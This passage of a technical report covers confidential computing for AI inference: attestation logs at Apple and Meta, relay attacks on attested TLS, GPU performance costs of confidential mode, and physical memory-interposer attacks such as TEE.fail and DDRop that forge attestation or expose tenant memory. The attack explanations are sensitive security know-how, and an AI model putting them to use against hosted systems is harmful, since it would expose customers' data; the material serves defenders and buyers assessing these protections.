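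Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for Apple's phones and computers. Apple publishes the software images that its servers run and lists their measurements in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements appear in the log. Researchers can download an image, check its hash against the log and study the software in a virtual machine on a Mac.

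Apple could still write software that spies on users, but it could not run it on their requests without listing it publicly, and an outsider might then find the spying code. Apple has released the source code of only some security-critical parts, so researchers have to analyse much of the system in compiled form, which takes longer and makes flaws easier to miss. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* counts Private Cloud Compute among the few tools that provide evidence about software while it runs, whereas audits usually check only whether a company followed its written policy.

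Meta uses the same approach for WhatsApp. The internet company Cloudflare keeps the log, and a phone connects only if Cloudflare has signed the measurements of the server's software. Meta gives eligible researchers the programs but keeps the models and system prompts private. Public logs often use a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that lets anyone detect a changed or deleted entry. According to Meta's paper, Cloudflare's log for this service is a simple list without such a tree, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly.

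Meta can also withdraw software that turns out to be unsafe. It publishes a new revocation list every three hours, and each list is valid for 24 hours. The server supplies the list to the phone, so a hostile host might be able to keep presenting an old list for up to a day after Meta withdraws a program.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose rebuilding a program from its source to check that the two match. This proves a match only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same file and hash. Compiling the program, packing it into a container and turning the container into the final image must all be reproducible. If any of these stages is not, auditors can use tools that compare a compiled program with its source, though this gives less certainty.

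The build tools need protection too. In a 2016 talk on SGX, Aumasson and Merino showed that one project's set-up downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection. Someone on the network could have replaced them with versions that inserted malicious code. If every auditor used the same infected tools, a reproducible build would give them all the same infected program and hash.

These checks take a lot of work, and most customers will rely on someone else to do them. Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026) argues that the infrastructure for attestation does not work at scale. Meta and Apple can make attestation work because they choose their own hardware and write the software at both ends. The insurer rents hardware it did not choose, and has to get reference values from the CPU maker, the GPU maker, the cloud company and the AI developer, then update them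 whenever one of the four changes something.

### Relay attacks on attested TLS

Many products combine attestation with the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on encryption keys. The server puts its attestation report in its TLS certificate, and the client checks both at once. Engineers call this intra-handshake attestation. It saves a round of messages but makes the sixth step, binding the report to the connection, very hard to do properly.

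Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, Viacheslav Dubeyko of IBM and Jean-Marie Jacquet of the University of Namur studied the problem with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu et al., 2026) lists seven ways of binding a report to a connection, none of which prevents relay attacks, in which a client accepts a report from a different machine than the one it is talking to. Sardar presented the results in July 2026 at a Vienna meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the TLS standard.

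| What the report is bound to | Where it is used |
|---|---|
| The random number that opens the TLS connection | Meta's system, in the August 2026 list |
| A separate random number for attestation | No known product |
| A value that both ends derive early in the handshake | No known product |
| The server's public key | No known product |
| Attestation number and early value | No known product |
| Attestation number and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project |
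| Attestation number, early value and public key | A proposed IETF standard |

Including a random number and the server's public key in the report does not protect the insurer if an attacker has obtained the server's private TLS key, perhaps through a software flaw. An attacker between the insurer and the server can pass the insurer's random number to the real server, which returns a genuine report with the right number and public key. The attacker forwards the report to the insurer and completes the handshake with the stolen private key. Every check succeeds, and the insurer sends its claims to the attacker. If the report contained only the random number, the attacker would not need the stolen key.

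The cause lies in the order in which TLS creates its keys. In the notation of Sardar (2026), slightly simplified:

- handshake key = f(s, L₁)
- application key = g(s, L₂)

Here s is the secret that the two ends agree on, L₁ is the record of messages up to the server's first reply, and L₂ is the record up to the end of the server's part of the handshake. The application key encrypts the prompts. That key depends on L₂, which includes the certificate that carries the attestation report, so the key does not exist yet when the server makes the report. Sardar and colleagues conclude that a report sent during the handshake may never provide a strong link to the application key. Their improved method links the report only to the handshake key.

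They recommend attesting after the handshake is complete. Both ends can then derive a value, called an exporter, from the connection, and the server includes it in its report. Suppose the exporter value is 41 for the insurer's connection to the attacker and 87 for the attacker's connection to the real server. The real server signs a report containing 87. The insurer's software finds that this doesn't match 41 and closes the connection before sending any data. A stolen TLS key no longer helps, because the attacker cannot make the approved software sign a value from a connection the software is not part of. An attacker who can forge reports could still succeed.

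The first official entry for the flaw, CVE-2026-33697, appeared in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. It concerns Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI computing. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel servers. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) states that no complete workaround exists, but suggests reducing the risk by updating firmware, setting stricter attestation rules and requiring both ends to present certificates from a recognised authority.

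Other suppliers followed in July. Privasys acknowledged the flaw in two of its programs, the Consortium's project closed its code repository, and the proposed IETF standard's authors withdrew it. Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, published its own advisory on 29 July. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), earlier versions of Contrast accepted a valid report from any machine. An attacker who could intercept the traffic and extract secrets from one machine in their possession could therefore impersonate a server in a guarded data centre.

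A client could guard against this by accepting only chips on a list, and Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised hosts. But Sardar and colleagues ask how an ordinary client would get a trustworthy list. A renter like the insurer would have to get it from the cloud company, one of the parties the insurer is trying not to trust.

Meta has changed its binding but does not appear to have moved attestation out of the handshake. IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), the September version of the same document, lists Meta's updated system among those that combine a random number and a public key. Meta's October paper still describes a certificate that carries both. Meta also routes requests through an outside relay that hides users' identities, which makes it harder to target a particular person but does not repair the binding.

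The dispute is mainly over how much of confidential computing the flaw discredits. Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS the core trust mechanism of confidential computing and one of its weakest links. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, accepts the finding in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* but objects to headlines that declare the whole technology broken. It argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol and left the hardware and remote attestation intact. Anjuna is right, because attesting after the handshake uses the same chips and reports, but customers whose product uses the broken method are still affected.

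The Cocos AI attack requires a stolen TLS key, and the Contrast attack requires forged reports or secrets from a machine under the attacker's physical control. Sardar and colleagues' claim that the attack works "even without physical access" therefore needs qualification. They note that its severity score exceeds those of several attacks on the chips themselves, but the scores are a poor guide because TEE.fail, which broke attestation outright, never received one. They expect ten more entries for flaws of this kind, three of them critical, though the scores are preliminary. Until suppliers have dealt with these flaws, a customer should ask whether a product attests after the handshake and binds the report to an exporter.

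## Measuring and reducing the cost

Confidential computing slows AI models mainly when data and commands travel between chips. Arithmetic on unencrypted data inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. The loss of throughput (the number of tokens a server produces per second) depends heavily on the software and the workload, and published losses range from zero to more than half. To match 100 ordinary servers, an operator would need about 103 confidential ones if each loses 3 per cent of its throughput, but about 154 if each loses 35 per cent.

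### A paired test on eight GPUs

Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai measured these losses in June 2026 for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They used one Intel server with eight B200 GPUs and ran each test twice with the same GPUs, disks and model files, once with the GPU's confidential mode on and the software in a TDX virtual machine, and once with neither. The difference between the two runs is therefore the combined loss from the CPU's and GPU's protection, and differences between machines cannot distort it.

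Asad and Grunseid attribute almost all the loss to two costs:

- **Commands to the GPU.** The CPU has to tell the GPU to start each calculation. Sending one command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 microseconds more. The delay is the same however much work the command starts.
- **Traffic between GPUs.** Encryption reduced the speed of NVLink copies by 11 to 18 per cent, and a short message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. This cost grows with the share of time that the GPUs spend exchanging results.

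Both overheads can be higher than these figures. In a group of eight GPUs, the overhead per command rose to about 31 microseconds. The paper also gives a 10 per cent loss for the operation in which GPUs add up their partial results, but its measurements show a drop from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is 16 per cent.

### From 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds

A language model writes its answer in steps, and each step produces one token for every request it is serving. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, on one B200 with eight requests at a time. It produced 1,772 tokens per second normally and 1,179 in confidential mode. The extra time per step follows from these figures:

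- Normal step: 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 milliseconds
- Confidential step: 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 milliseconds
- Difference: 2.28 milliseconds
- Commands that would explain it: 2.28 milliseconds ÷ 12.25 microseconds ≈ 186

The serving program, vLLM, sends about 185 commands per step, so the delay per command accounts for the whole loss. Each step took 50 per cent longer, equivalent to a 33 per cent fall in throughput. Benchmarks quote both kinds of figure, so readers need to know which is being used.

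The remedy is to send fewer commands. A CUDA graph lets a program record a series of commands once and have the GPU replay them all with a single command. vLLM already uses these graphs, but it breaks the series at every attention layer of the model, so 185 commands remain.

To test the effect of a complete graph, Asad and Grunseid wrote a program that imitates a language model and needs 181 commands per step. When the program sent the commands one by one, confidential mode lengthened each step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. With the whole step in one graph, confidential mode lengthened it only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, or 4 per cent.

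The first of these results also shows that the 12-microsecond rule is rough. The rule predicts a loss of 2.2 milliseconds for 181 commands, but the program lost 3.7. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a minimum.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, traced a 26 per cent loss in vLLM on a B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, to 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU rather than to slow commands. Each copy took about 1.36 milliseconds longer in confidential mode, which explains 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. However, Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, also tested a B300 and found that a command took 26 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 7.4. The teams used different models and versions of vLLM, so commands may matter more in one set-up and copies in another. Either way, software runs faster if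 it crosses between CPU and GPU less often.

### Waiting for each token

After every step, the CPU has to copy the new tokens from the GPU. Serving programs normally request this copy and prepare the next step while they wait. In confidential mode, the request blocks the program until the copy is finished, and the GPU sits idle.

On the standard version of SGLang, another serving program, this reduced Qwen3-8B's throughput by between 34 and 39 per cent. With 64 requests at a time, GPU utilisation fell from 74 to 57 per cent. Power use fell from 687 to 543 watts, but only because the GPU was doing less work.

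Programmers can fix this by moving the copy to a separate worker thread, so that the main program never waits for it. With this and other patches, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of under 1 per cent on Qwen2.5-72B, whether it served one request or 32. In ten further tests with different prompt and answer lengths, the median loss was 1.2 per cent and the worst was 6.5 per cent.

The patched model was nine times the size of the unpatched one, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode reduced throughput on an H200 by 8 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but by only 1 per cent for one with 70 billion. Yin and Wang's comparison is cleaner because they kept the model the same. When they turned off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling, which prepares the next step early, throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second.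 Throughput without confidential mode was 4,522, so changing this setting recovered 57 per cent of the loss.

### Results by workload

Asad and Grunseid used MiniMax-M2.7 for their tests on several GPUs. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, only some of which it uses for each token. "Long answers" in the table are 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode | Main cause |
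|---|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% of throughput in most tests | Few delays remain |
| One GPU, stock software | 34–39% of throughput | GPU waits for token copies |
| Four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% of throughput | Encrypted NVLink |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% of throughput | Encrypted NVLink |
| Eight GPUs, 256-token answers | About 14% of throughput | Encrypted NVLink while reading the prompt |
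| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% more time | Encrypted NVLink |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time | Encrypted NVLink |

The loss is smaller for longer answers because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt. Generating each token afterwards takes much less traffic, so a longer answer spreads the prompt's overhead over more tokens. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss was 14.4 per cent for answers of 256 tokens, 10.1 for 512, 7.0 for 1,024 and 1.1 for 2,048.

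This is a disadvantage for the insurer, whose summaries of medical claims might be only 200 words long. Its loss will also depend on how the software divides the model. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs, which must then combine their results. When Asad and Grunseid divided MiniMax partly this way, the loss grew from 9.0 per cent with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5 per cent with 32,000-token prompts. They then ran Qwen3.5-397B, the large model in the earlier example, with whole experts on different GPUs and no tensor parallelism. Its loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 per cent as the prompts grew. All the answers in these tests were 256 tokens long, so the second arrangement would suit an insurer with long claims and short summaries.

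Small differences between these results mean little. One test, with 2,048-token answers and 32 requests at a time, showed a loss of 4.8 per cent in one series and 1.1 per cent in another. Asad and Grunseid then repeated it five times in each mode, in two sessions, and got median losses of 3.6 and 2.8 per cent. They ran most of the other MiniMax tests only once, with noise of about two percentage points either way. An early run showed a 16 per cent loss on a workload whose actual loss was 2 per cent, because previous programs had left the GPU in a bad state. After that, they restarted the machine between runs.

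Other teams find small losses on tuned software and large ones on other software. NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but only two of its 14 throughput results on the B300 reach that level. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil runs models in confidential mode, found that the time per token rose by about 1 per cent on software that NVIDIA had tuned. With stock vLLM on eight B300s, it rose by 118 per cent for a single request and by 49 per cent for 32 requests with long prompts.

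They measured larger throughput losses in training than Asad and Grunseid did. Throughput fell by 21 per cent when retraining all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on eight B300s. It fell by 30 per cent with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights, because LoRA gives the GPUs less arithmetic to do between delays. A company planning to fine-tune models should budget for these higher figures until it has tested its own set-up.

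### Loading a model

Encryption slows large transfers from CPU to GPU far more than it slows transfers over NVLink. Asad and Grunseid measured CPU-to-GPU speeds of 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it. At those speeds, 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 29 seconds to load instead of 2. Another of their tests reached about 10 gigabytes per second, which would reduce the loading time to about 10 seconds. Asad and Grunseid do not explain the difference between the two tests.

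Better software can speed up encrypted transfers. Within one CUDA context, a program's session with the GPU, these transfers have to queue, however many threads the program uses. Yin and Wang prepared eight contexts in advance and used them in parallel, which cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 63 gigabytes, from 287 seconds to 8.4. Eight ordinary loading threads had already cut the time to 57 seconds, so much of the original delay came from an inefficient loading program.

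A server that runs for weeks loads its weights once, so half a minute hardly matters. The delay matters more to an operator that often switches models or has to recover quickly from a crash.

### Results on the older H100

Studies of the H100 had already shown that the links caused most of the delay. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, by Yang, Sonji and Jog, found that calculations took 0.48 per cent longer, while copies took 5.8 times as long on average. Encrypted transfers reached at most 3.03 gigabytes per second. Sending a command took 1.42 times as long, a much smaller increase than on the B200.

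Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured throughput losses of 4 to 8 per cent for language models on an H100. They also ran models entirely on Intel CPUs, where protection added less than 10 per cent overhead on a single processor. They found that using protected CPUs could sometimes be cheaper than renting a confidential H100.

More recent tests on the same GPU gave higher losses. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented one from Google Cloud and reported gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two models at a fixed rate of requests. They calculated the gaps as a percentage of the slower speed. As a percentage of the normal speed, which most of the other studies use, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues advise customers to reserve 15 to 25 per cent more capacity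 at first and then test their own workload.

Faster GPUs can increase the percentage loss, because they finish the arithmetic sooner while the delays on the links stay about the same. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10 per cent on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26 per cent on the much faster B300.

### Settings that reduce the cost

The tests suggest several changes that operators and customers can make:

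- Record as much of each step as possible in CUDA graphs.
- Choose serving software that copies tokens on a worker thread. If vLLM does not yet do this, try turning off asynchronous scheduling.
- Serve many requests together, so that they share the delay of each command.
- Split the model across no more GPUs than it needs. MiniMax on four B200s ran at 94 per cent of its speed on eight.
- For long prompts, put whole experts on different GPUs instead of splitting every layer.
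- Keep the weights and the KV cache, the model's stored working data for each conversation, in GPU memory. In a test on a B300 that fetched the cache back from CPU memory, the wait for the first token was 405 milliseconds normally and 935 in confidential mode.
- Avoid "pinned" memory, which programmers normally use to speed up transfers to the GPU. Verma and Drean found that it fell from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11, while ordinary memory still managed 15.
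- Retest speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. It raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from about 21–26 per cent to 70.
- Train with 16-bit numbers. In confidential mode, 8-bit training took 18.0 seconds per step and 16-bit training 15.8.

Operators do not need to plan for more electricity or much more memory when they use confidential mode. On a B200, it reserves about 700 megabytes of the GPU's roughly 183 gigabytes.

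### Lost tools and missing measurements

Confidential mode leaves engineers with fewer tools for finding the remaining delays because it disables the GPU's performance counters and restricts detailed timing. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, can no longer trace work inside the GPU, and CUDA's usual timers may return negative durations. Programs that use those timers to choose the fastest version of a calculation may therefore choose a slow one without reporting an error. NVIDIA's patches switch these programs to a different clock on the GPU. Engineers can still trace the CPU's side of the work and measure total throughput.

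Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long a confidential virtual machine takes to start or pass attestation. NVIDIA says attestation normally happens once, at start-up, and does not delay individual requests. The wait could still matter to an operator that starts extra servers when demand rises suddenly. NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance* recommends timing attestation, key release, and model decryption and loading on the hardware the customer will use.

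They also left out traffic between servers. Some operators process prompts on one server and generate the answers on another, which means sending the KV cache across the network. Because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs and network cards, Asad and Grunseid expect this setup to be harder to run well, but they give no figure for the loss.

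## Attacks by someone who can touch the server

Attestation depends on secrets that a server's processor keeps in encrypted memory. Someone who can open the server and fit an interposer may be able to extract those secrets or make the processor sign a false report. Since September 2025, university researchers have published four attacks that use interposers costing about $50 to $1,000. Companies that rely on trusted execution environments had often argued that such attacks needed a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment.

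### Watching memory and changing it

A passive interposer records the traffic between the processor and a memory module. The traffic is encrypted, but the attacker can look for the repeated ciphertext that AES-XTS produces. An active interposer changes the traffic. It can redirect or block a write without the attacker having to decrypt anything. Active attacks work because server processors do not check that the data they read from memory is the data most recently written there.

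In both cases the attacker usually also controls the host's software, as the operator does. Processors keep recently used data in their caches, so many requests never reach the memory modules. An attacker who controls the host can arrange for a secret to be stored in the module under observation and make the processor fetch it from there rather than from a cache.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) described Membuster, an early attack of this kind. Membuster worked out what a protected program was doing from the addresses the program requested, which travel to memory unencrypted. Later researchers cited the paper for an estimate that the equipment cost about $170,000.

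Two much cheaper attacks followed on 30 September 2025, both on servers that use DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, a passive attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an SGX attestation key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs on encrypted data, and received a secret that its approved machines share.

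Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is an active attack. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) prices the two teams' interposers at $50 to $1,000, with Battering RAM's at $50. The Hacker News (2025) reported that this interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so the firmware's checks find nothing wrong, and later redirects protected addresses. The researchers could then read and write SGX-protected memory at will. KU Leuven (2025) says that someone with access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

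Newer servers use DDR5 memory, which runs faster and has a different command format that blocks Battering RAM's address manipulation. For about a month, operators could hope that their DDR5 servers were safe from such attacks.

### TEE.fail and the repeated ciphertexts

In October 2025 the WireTap researchers published TEE.fail, the first memory-interposer attack on DDR5 servers. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand supplies for under $1,000, less than a hundredth of the earlier estimate, and concluded that hobbyists could afford such an attack.

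Chuang and colleagues mainly targeted a key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestation reports. To sign something, the processor's software does a calculation with a secret number, k. It splits k into short groups of bits and looks up each group in a table of precomputed values. The researchers made a dictionary matching ciphertexts to table entries, then watched the lookups to recover k.

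A toy version has groups of two bits and a table with four entries:

| Bits of k | Ciphertext seen on the memory bus |
|---|---|
| 00 | 7C |
| 01 | 19 |
| 10 | E4 |
| 11 | A0 |

If the observer sees E4, 19, 19, A0 during signing, k must be 10010111. The same principle applies to real values of k, which are much longer. Anyone who knows k and the finished signature can calculate the signing key with simple arithmetic. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation.

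The machine was fully updated and had the status "UpToDate", the highest level of trust in Intel's attestation system, so the owner could not have prevented the attack by installing a patch. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the affected DDR5 platforms.

Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key directly from Secret Network's protected program, which gave them the master key for the whole network without a forged report. Better protection for Intel's attestation key would therefore not have been enough to keep the network secure. The same attack could work on any program that handles keys in a recognisable pattern.

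AMD's latest servers are vulnerable too. On Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine. Ciphertext Hiding does not prevent this, because an interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the wires, not through the processor.

### Why one stolen key affects other machines

Intel issues a certificate for a key in each processor. That key is used to certify a second key, which signs the attestation reports for both SGX and TDX. An attacker who steals the first key can create a second key on any computer and use it to sign a report with any contents. The Ritual employee writes that the researchers signed a TDX report full of nonsensical measurements, and that Intel's verification software still rated it UpToDate.

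A forged report can therefore pass every check that the AI developer's key service makes. The key service would then send the key for the weights to an unprotected computer.

Without touching the insurer's server, the thief could buy a different one, extract its key at home and use that key to impersonate a machine in a guarded data centre. An outsider would still have to obtain the encrypted weights or divert the insurer's traffic. The operator already stores the weights and runs the network, so it could use an extracted key much more easily.

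Revocation helps only after someone discovers the theft. Intel can withdraw the certificate of a processor it knows is compromised, but a careful thief would put the correct measurements in each forged report, so Intel would have no reason to suspect the processor.

The stolen key also defeated attestation for NVIDIA GPUs. The developer relies on the CPU's report for evidence that the right GPU was checked, and Chuang and colleagues could forge that report. They took a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer and presented it as their own.

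The researchers demonstrated this on dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers under TDX. Two applications built on dstack, a chat interface for a language model and an interactive programming notebook service, passed NVIDIA attestation while running with no TEE protection. The researchers made the customer falsely believe that a protected GPU was doing the work, without breaking into a GPU or reading its memory.

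### DDRop and the missing writes

TEE.fail reads memory but does not change it. Its second-hand equipment is bulky and forces the server to run its memory more slowly than usual, which an operator might notice. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an active attack on DDR5. De Meulemeester and colleagues put the cost of parts at $159 per device for a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. The device runs at the memory's normal speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

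DDRop drops selected writes to memory. The interposer makes a write command look corrupted, so the memory module discards it. The interposer then blocks the module's error message, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. If DDRop dropped the write that withdraws a dismissed employee's access, the old permission would stay in force.

De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to attack the tables that TDX uses to decide which physical memory each virtual machine may reach. Only Intel's trusted firmware can write to these tables. Before using a new table, the firmware fills it with empty entries. The researchers dropped those writes, so the table kept contents they had prepared in advance. This step worked every time and let a virtual machine under their control address any location in the server's memory.

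The TDX integrity mode determines what an attacker can do next. In the default mode, logical integrity, De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked another tenant's virtual machine. Anything they wrote to its control records decrypted to random noise, because those records use a different key. But one bit in the records puts the machine in debug mode, and random noise sets that bit half the time. An attacker would therefore need two attempts on average, and would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding within five.

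Once the bit was set, the host could copy the victim's memory in plaintext through Intel's ordinary debugging functions. The researchers then restored the original ciphertext, and the victim kept running with its attestation status unchanged. The developer's key service would reject a machine that started in debug mode, but an attacker can switch it to debug mode after the service has released the key. The insurer's copied memory could include medical claims and the session keys that protect traffic to the GPU.

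A second attack also works in the optional cryptographic integrity mode. The attackers started their own virtual machine with hostile software of their choice, then overwrote the record of what it ran at launch with the measurement of an approved program. The message authentication code did not stop them because the record uses that machine's own key. The TDX firmware then produced a valid report for the hostile machine.

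| Result on Intel TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading another tenant's memory | Shown | Not shown |
| Switching another tenant's machine to debug mode | Shown | Not shown |
| Giving the attacker's own machine a false measurement | Shown | Shown |

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, since earlier ones only read data from it. De Meulemeester and colleagues state that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD servers, but they attribute the forged attestation reports to TDX. Their claim for AMD's SEV-SNP is therefore weaker than their claim for TDX, although the headline says the attack "breaks" both.

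To use DDRop, an attacker must fit a board to the server and control its hypervisor and start-up firmware, as a hostile operator would. Once the board is in place, the rest of the attack happens in software, so one person can fit the board and another can steal the data. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the person fitting the board might be a technician or contractor, someone who tampers with the server during delivery, or an official with the legal power to demand access.

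### The dispute over scope

Intel and AMD accept that the 2025 attacks work but do not treat them as flaws in their products. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection AES-XTS offers, as its 2021 paper on server SGX had explained. It said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, and took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD announced no planned mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because SEV-SNP's published threat model excludes physical attacks.

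Intel also had some warning of DDRop. In its October 2025 statement, it thanked two employees of the security company Fortanix, who had described a potential interposer attack that could replay old memory contents. DDRop, which achieves a similar effect by dropping writes, became public eleven months later. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about it before publication.

The first version of SGX was designed to withstand someone who could rewrite the memory chips, and Intel has claimed some protection against physical attacks for TDX as well. Keysight therefore overstates when it writes that threat models for confidential computing "have always excluded physical attacks". An Intel white paper says that TDX helps against "limited forms" of physical attack on memory, including some active attacks on the memory connection. Kodalapura, also writing for Intel, lists protection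 against "simple" physical attacks such as memory probing. A buyer could reasonably expect those words to cover an attack with a $159 board that takes minutes to fit.

The researchers answer that customers use these products because they do not want to trust the operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. If security depends on who can reach the memory modules, the company that runs the chip is again responsible for securing it. Chuang and colleagues found the widest gap in blockchain networks, where anyone can often join with a home server that passes attestation. One of their targets was a test set-up of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum. They showed that a dishonest operator could read its secrets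 and profit by trading ahead of its users.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing firmware before moving to Apple, argues that the technology should have the more modest goal of making it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customer data. In the Ritual employee's post, Glaze is quoted as calling it a bad threat model to treat the host as untrusted, because no security layer has ever been unbreakable. A cloud company also has little reason to steal the data itself, since one whistleblower could destroy its business.

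That argument is persuasive for a large cloud company as a whole, but weaker for a single bribed technician, who has no multibillion-dollar business to lose. Intel and AMD published the limits of their designs, but the exclusion covers the operator's own staff, and the insurer was paying for protection from them.

### What each remedy would stop

Customers and operators have several partial remedies. The table compares them, assuming that each works as intended.

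| Remedy | Key theft, as in TEE.fail | Reading a tenant's memory with DDRop | False measurement with DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded site | Harder at that site, no effect elsewhere | Harder | Harder at that site, no effect elsewhere |
| Proof of location or list of approved processors | Stops forgeries that use an outside processor's key | No effect | Stops it on outside servers |
| Cryptographic integrity | No effect | Blocks the published attack | No effect |
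| Memory encryption with freshness | Blocks the published attack | Blocks the published attack | Blocks the published attack |

Guards and locked rooms help because an interposer attack requires a person at the server. According to the Ritual employee, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An outsider would struggle to bring equipment in, attach it to a live server and leave unnoticed. But the employee also says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, and an insider with permission to open servers might find that much time. DDRop leaves even less trace because the board can stay in place.

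Operators can reduce this risk by sending technicians in pairs, recording every time someone opens a server, and comparing its memory modules with photographs taken at delivery. These measures do not help a customer who suspects the operator itself.

### Proving where a processor is

A guarded site protects a remote customer only if the customer knows that the server is there. An ordinary attestation report does not show where the server is, as Rezabek and colleagues pointed out before the 2025 attacks. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance, in which the chip maker confirms that the processor is genuine and the data centre operator confirms that the machine is in its building.

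The large cloud companies differ in how much they confirm. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*:

- Microsoft's Azure gives each confidential virtual machine a certificate that leads back to Microsoft, so the customer can tell that it is running in Azure. The underlying hardware report, however, measures a layer of Microsoft's software instead of the customer's system.
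- Google did not sign any such statement for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines. It publishes the firmware they use, so someone could run that firmware on a TDX server in a basement and get a report that looks as if it came from Google. Google was reportedly working on a fix. Its more restricted container service, Confidential Space, does provide a signed statement.
- Amazon signs the reports for its Nitro system itself, which makes them simple to check. But Nitro does not encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's systems do, so it gives no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.

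Intel has designed a standard method called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator signs a statement that it controls a processor with a particular identifier, and the customer checks that the same identifier appears in the attestation report. Smaller hosting companies could use it as easily as large cloud providers. It also helps after a theft, because resetting the processor gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless. The tools for it had not been released when the Ritual employee wrote, and no one had announced an equivalent for AMD.

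Several blockchain companies support another scheme, Proof of Cloud, which does not require the operator's cooperation. People visit a site and confirm that certain processors are there. This manual stage was the only one working, and checking every processor in a large cloud company's fleet this way would be impractical.

A reader of the Ritual employee's post objected that it first explains why TEEs cannot be trusted and then recommends trusting a few cloud companies. The employee replied that the attacks require physical access to the machine, and that a cloud company's signature shows the attacker doesn't have it. This is a good answer if the attacker is a stranger running their own server, but it doesn't help the insurer, who suspects the company that provides the signature.

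### Lists of approved processors

A stricter method is to accept reports only from processors on a list. The developer's key service would then reject a report signed with a key from any other chip, even if Intel's certificate was valid. Chuang and colleagues recommend this approach, and several of the networks they attacked have adopted it or a similar one. Secret Network now admits machines hosted on Azure automatically, while other machines need a place on a list or a vote by the network's members.

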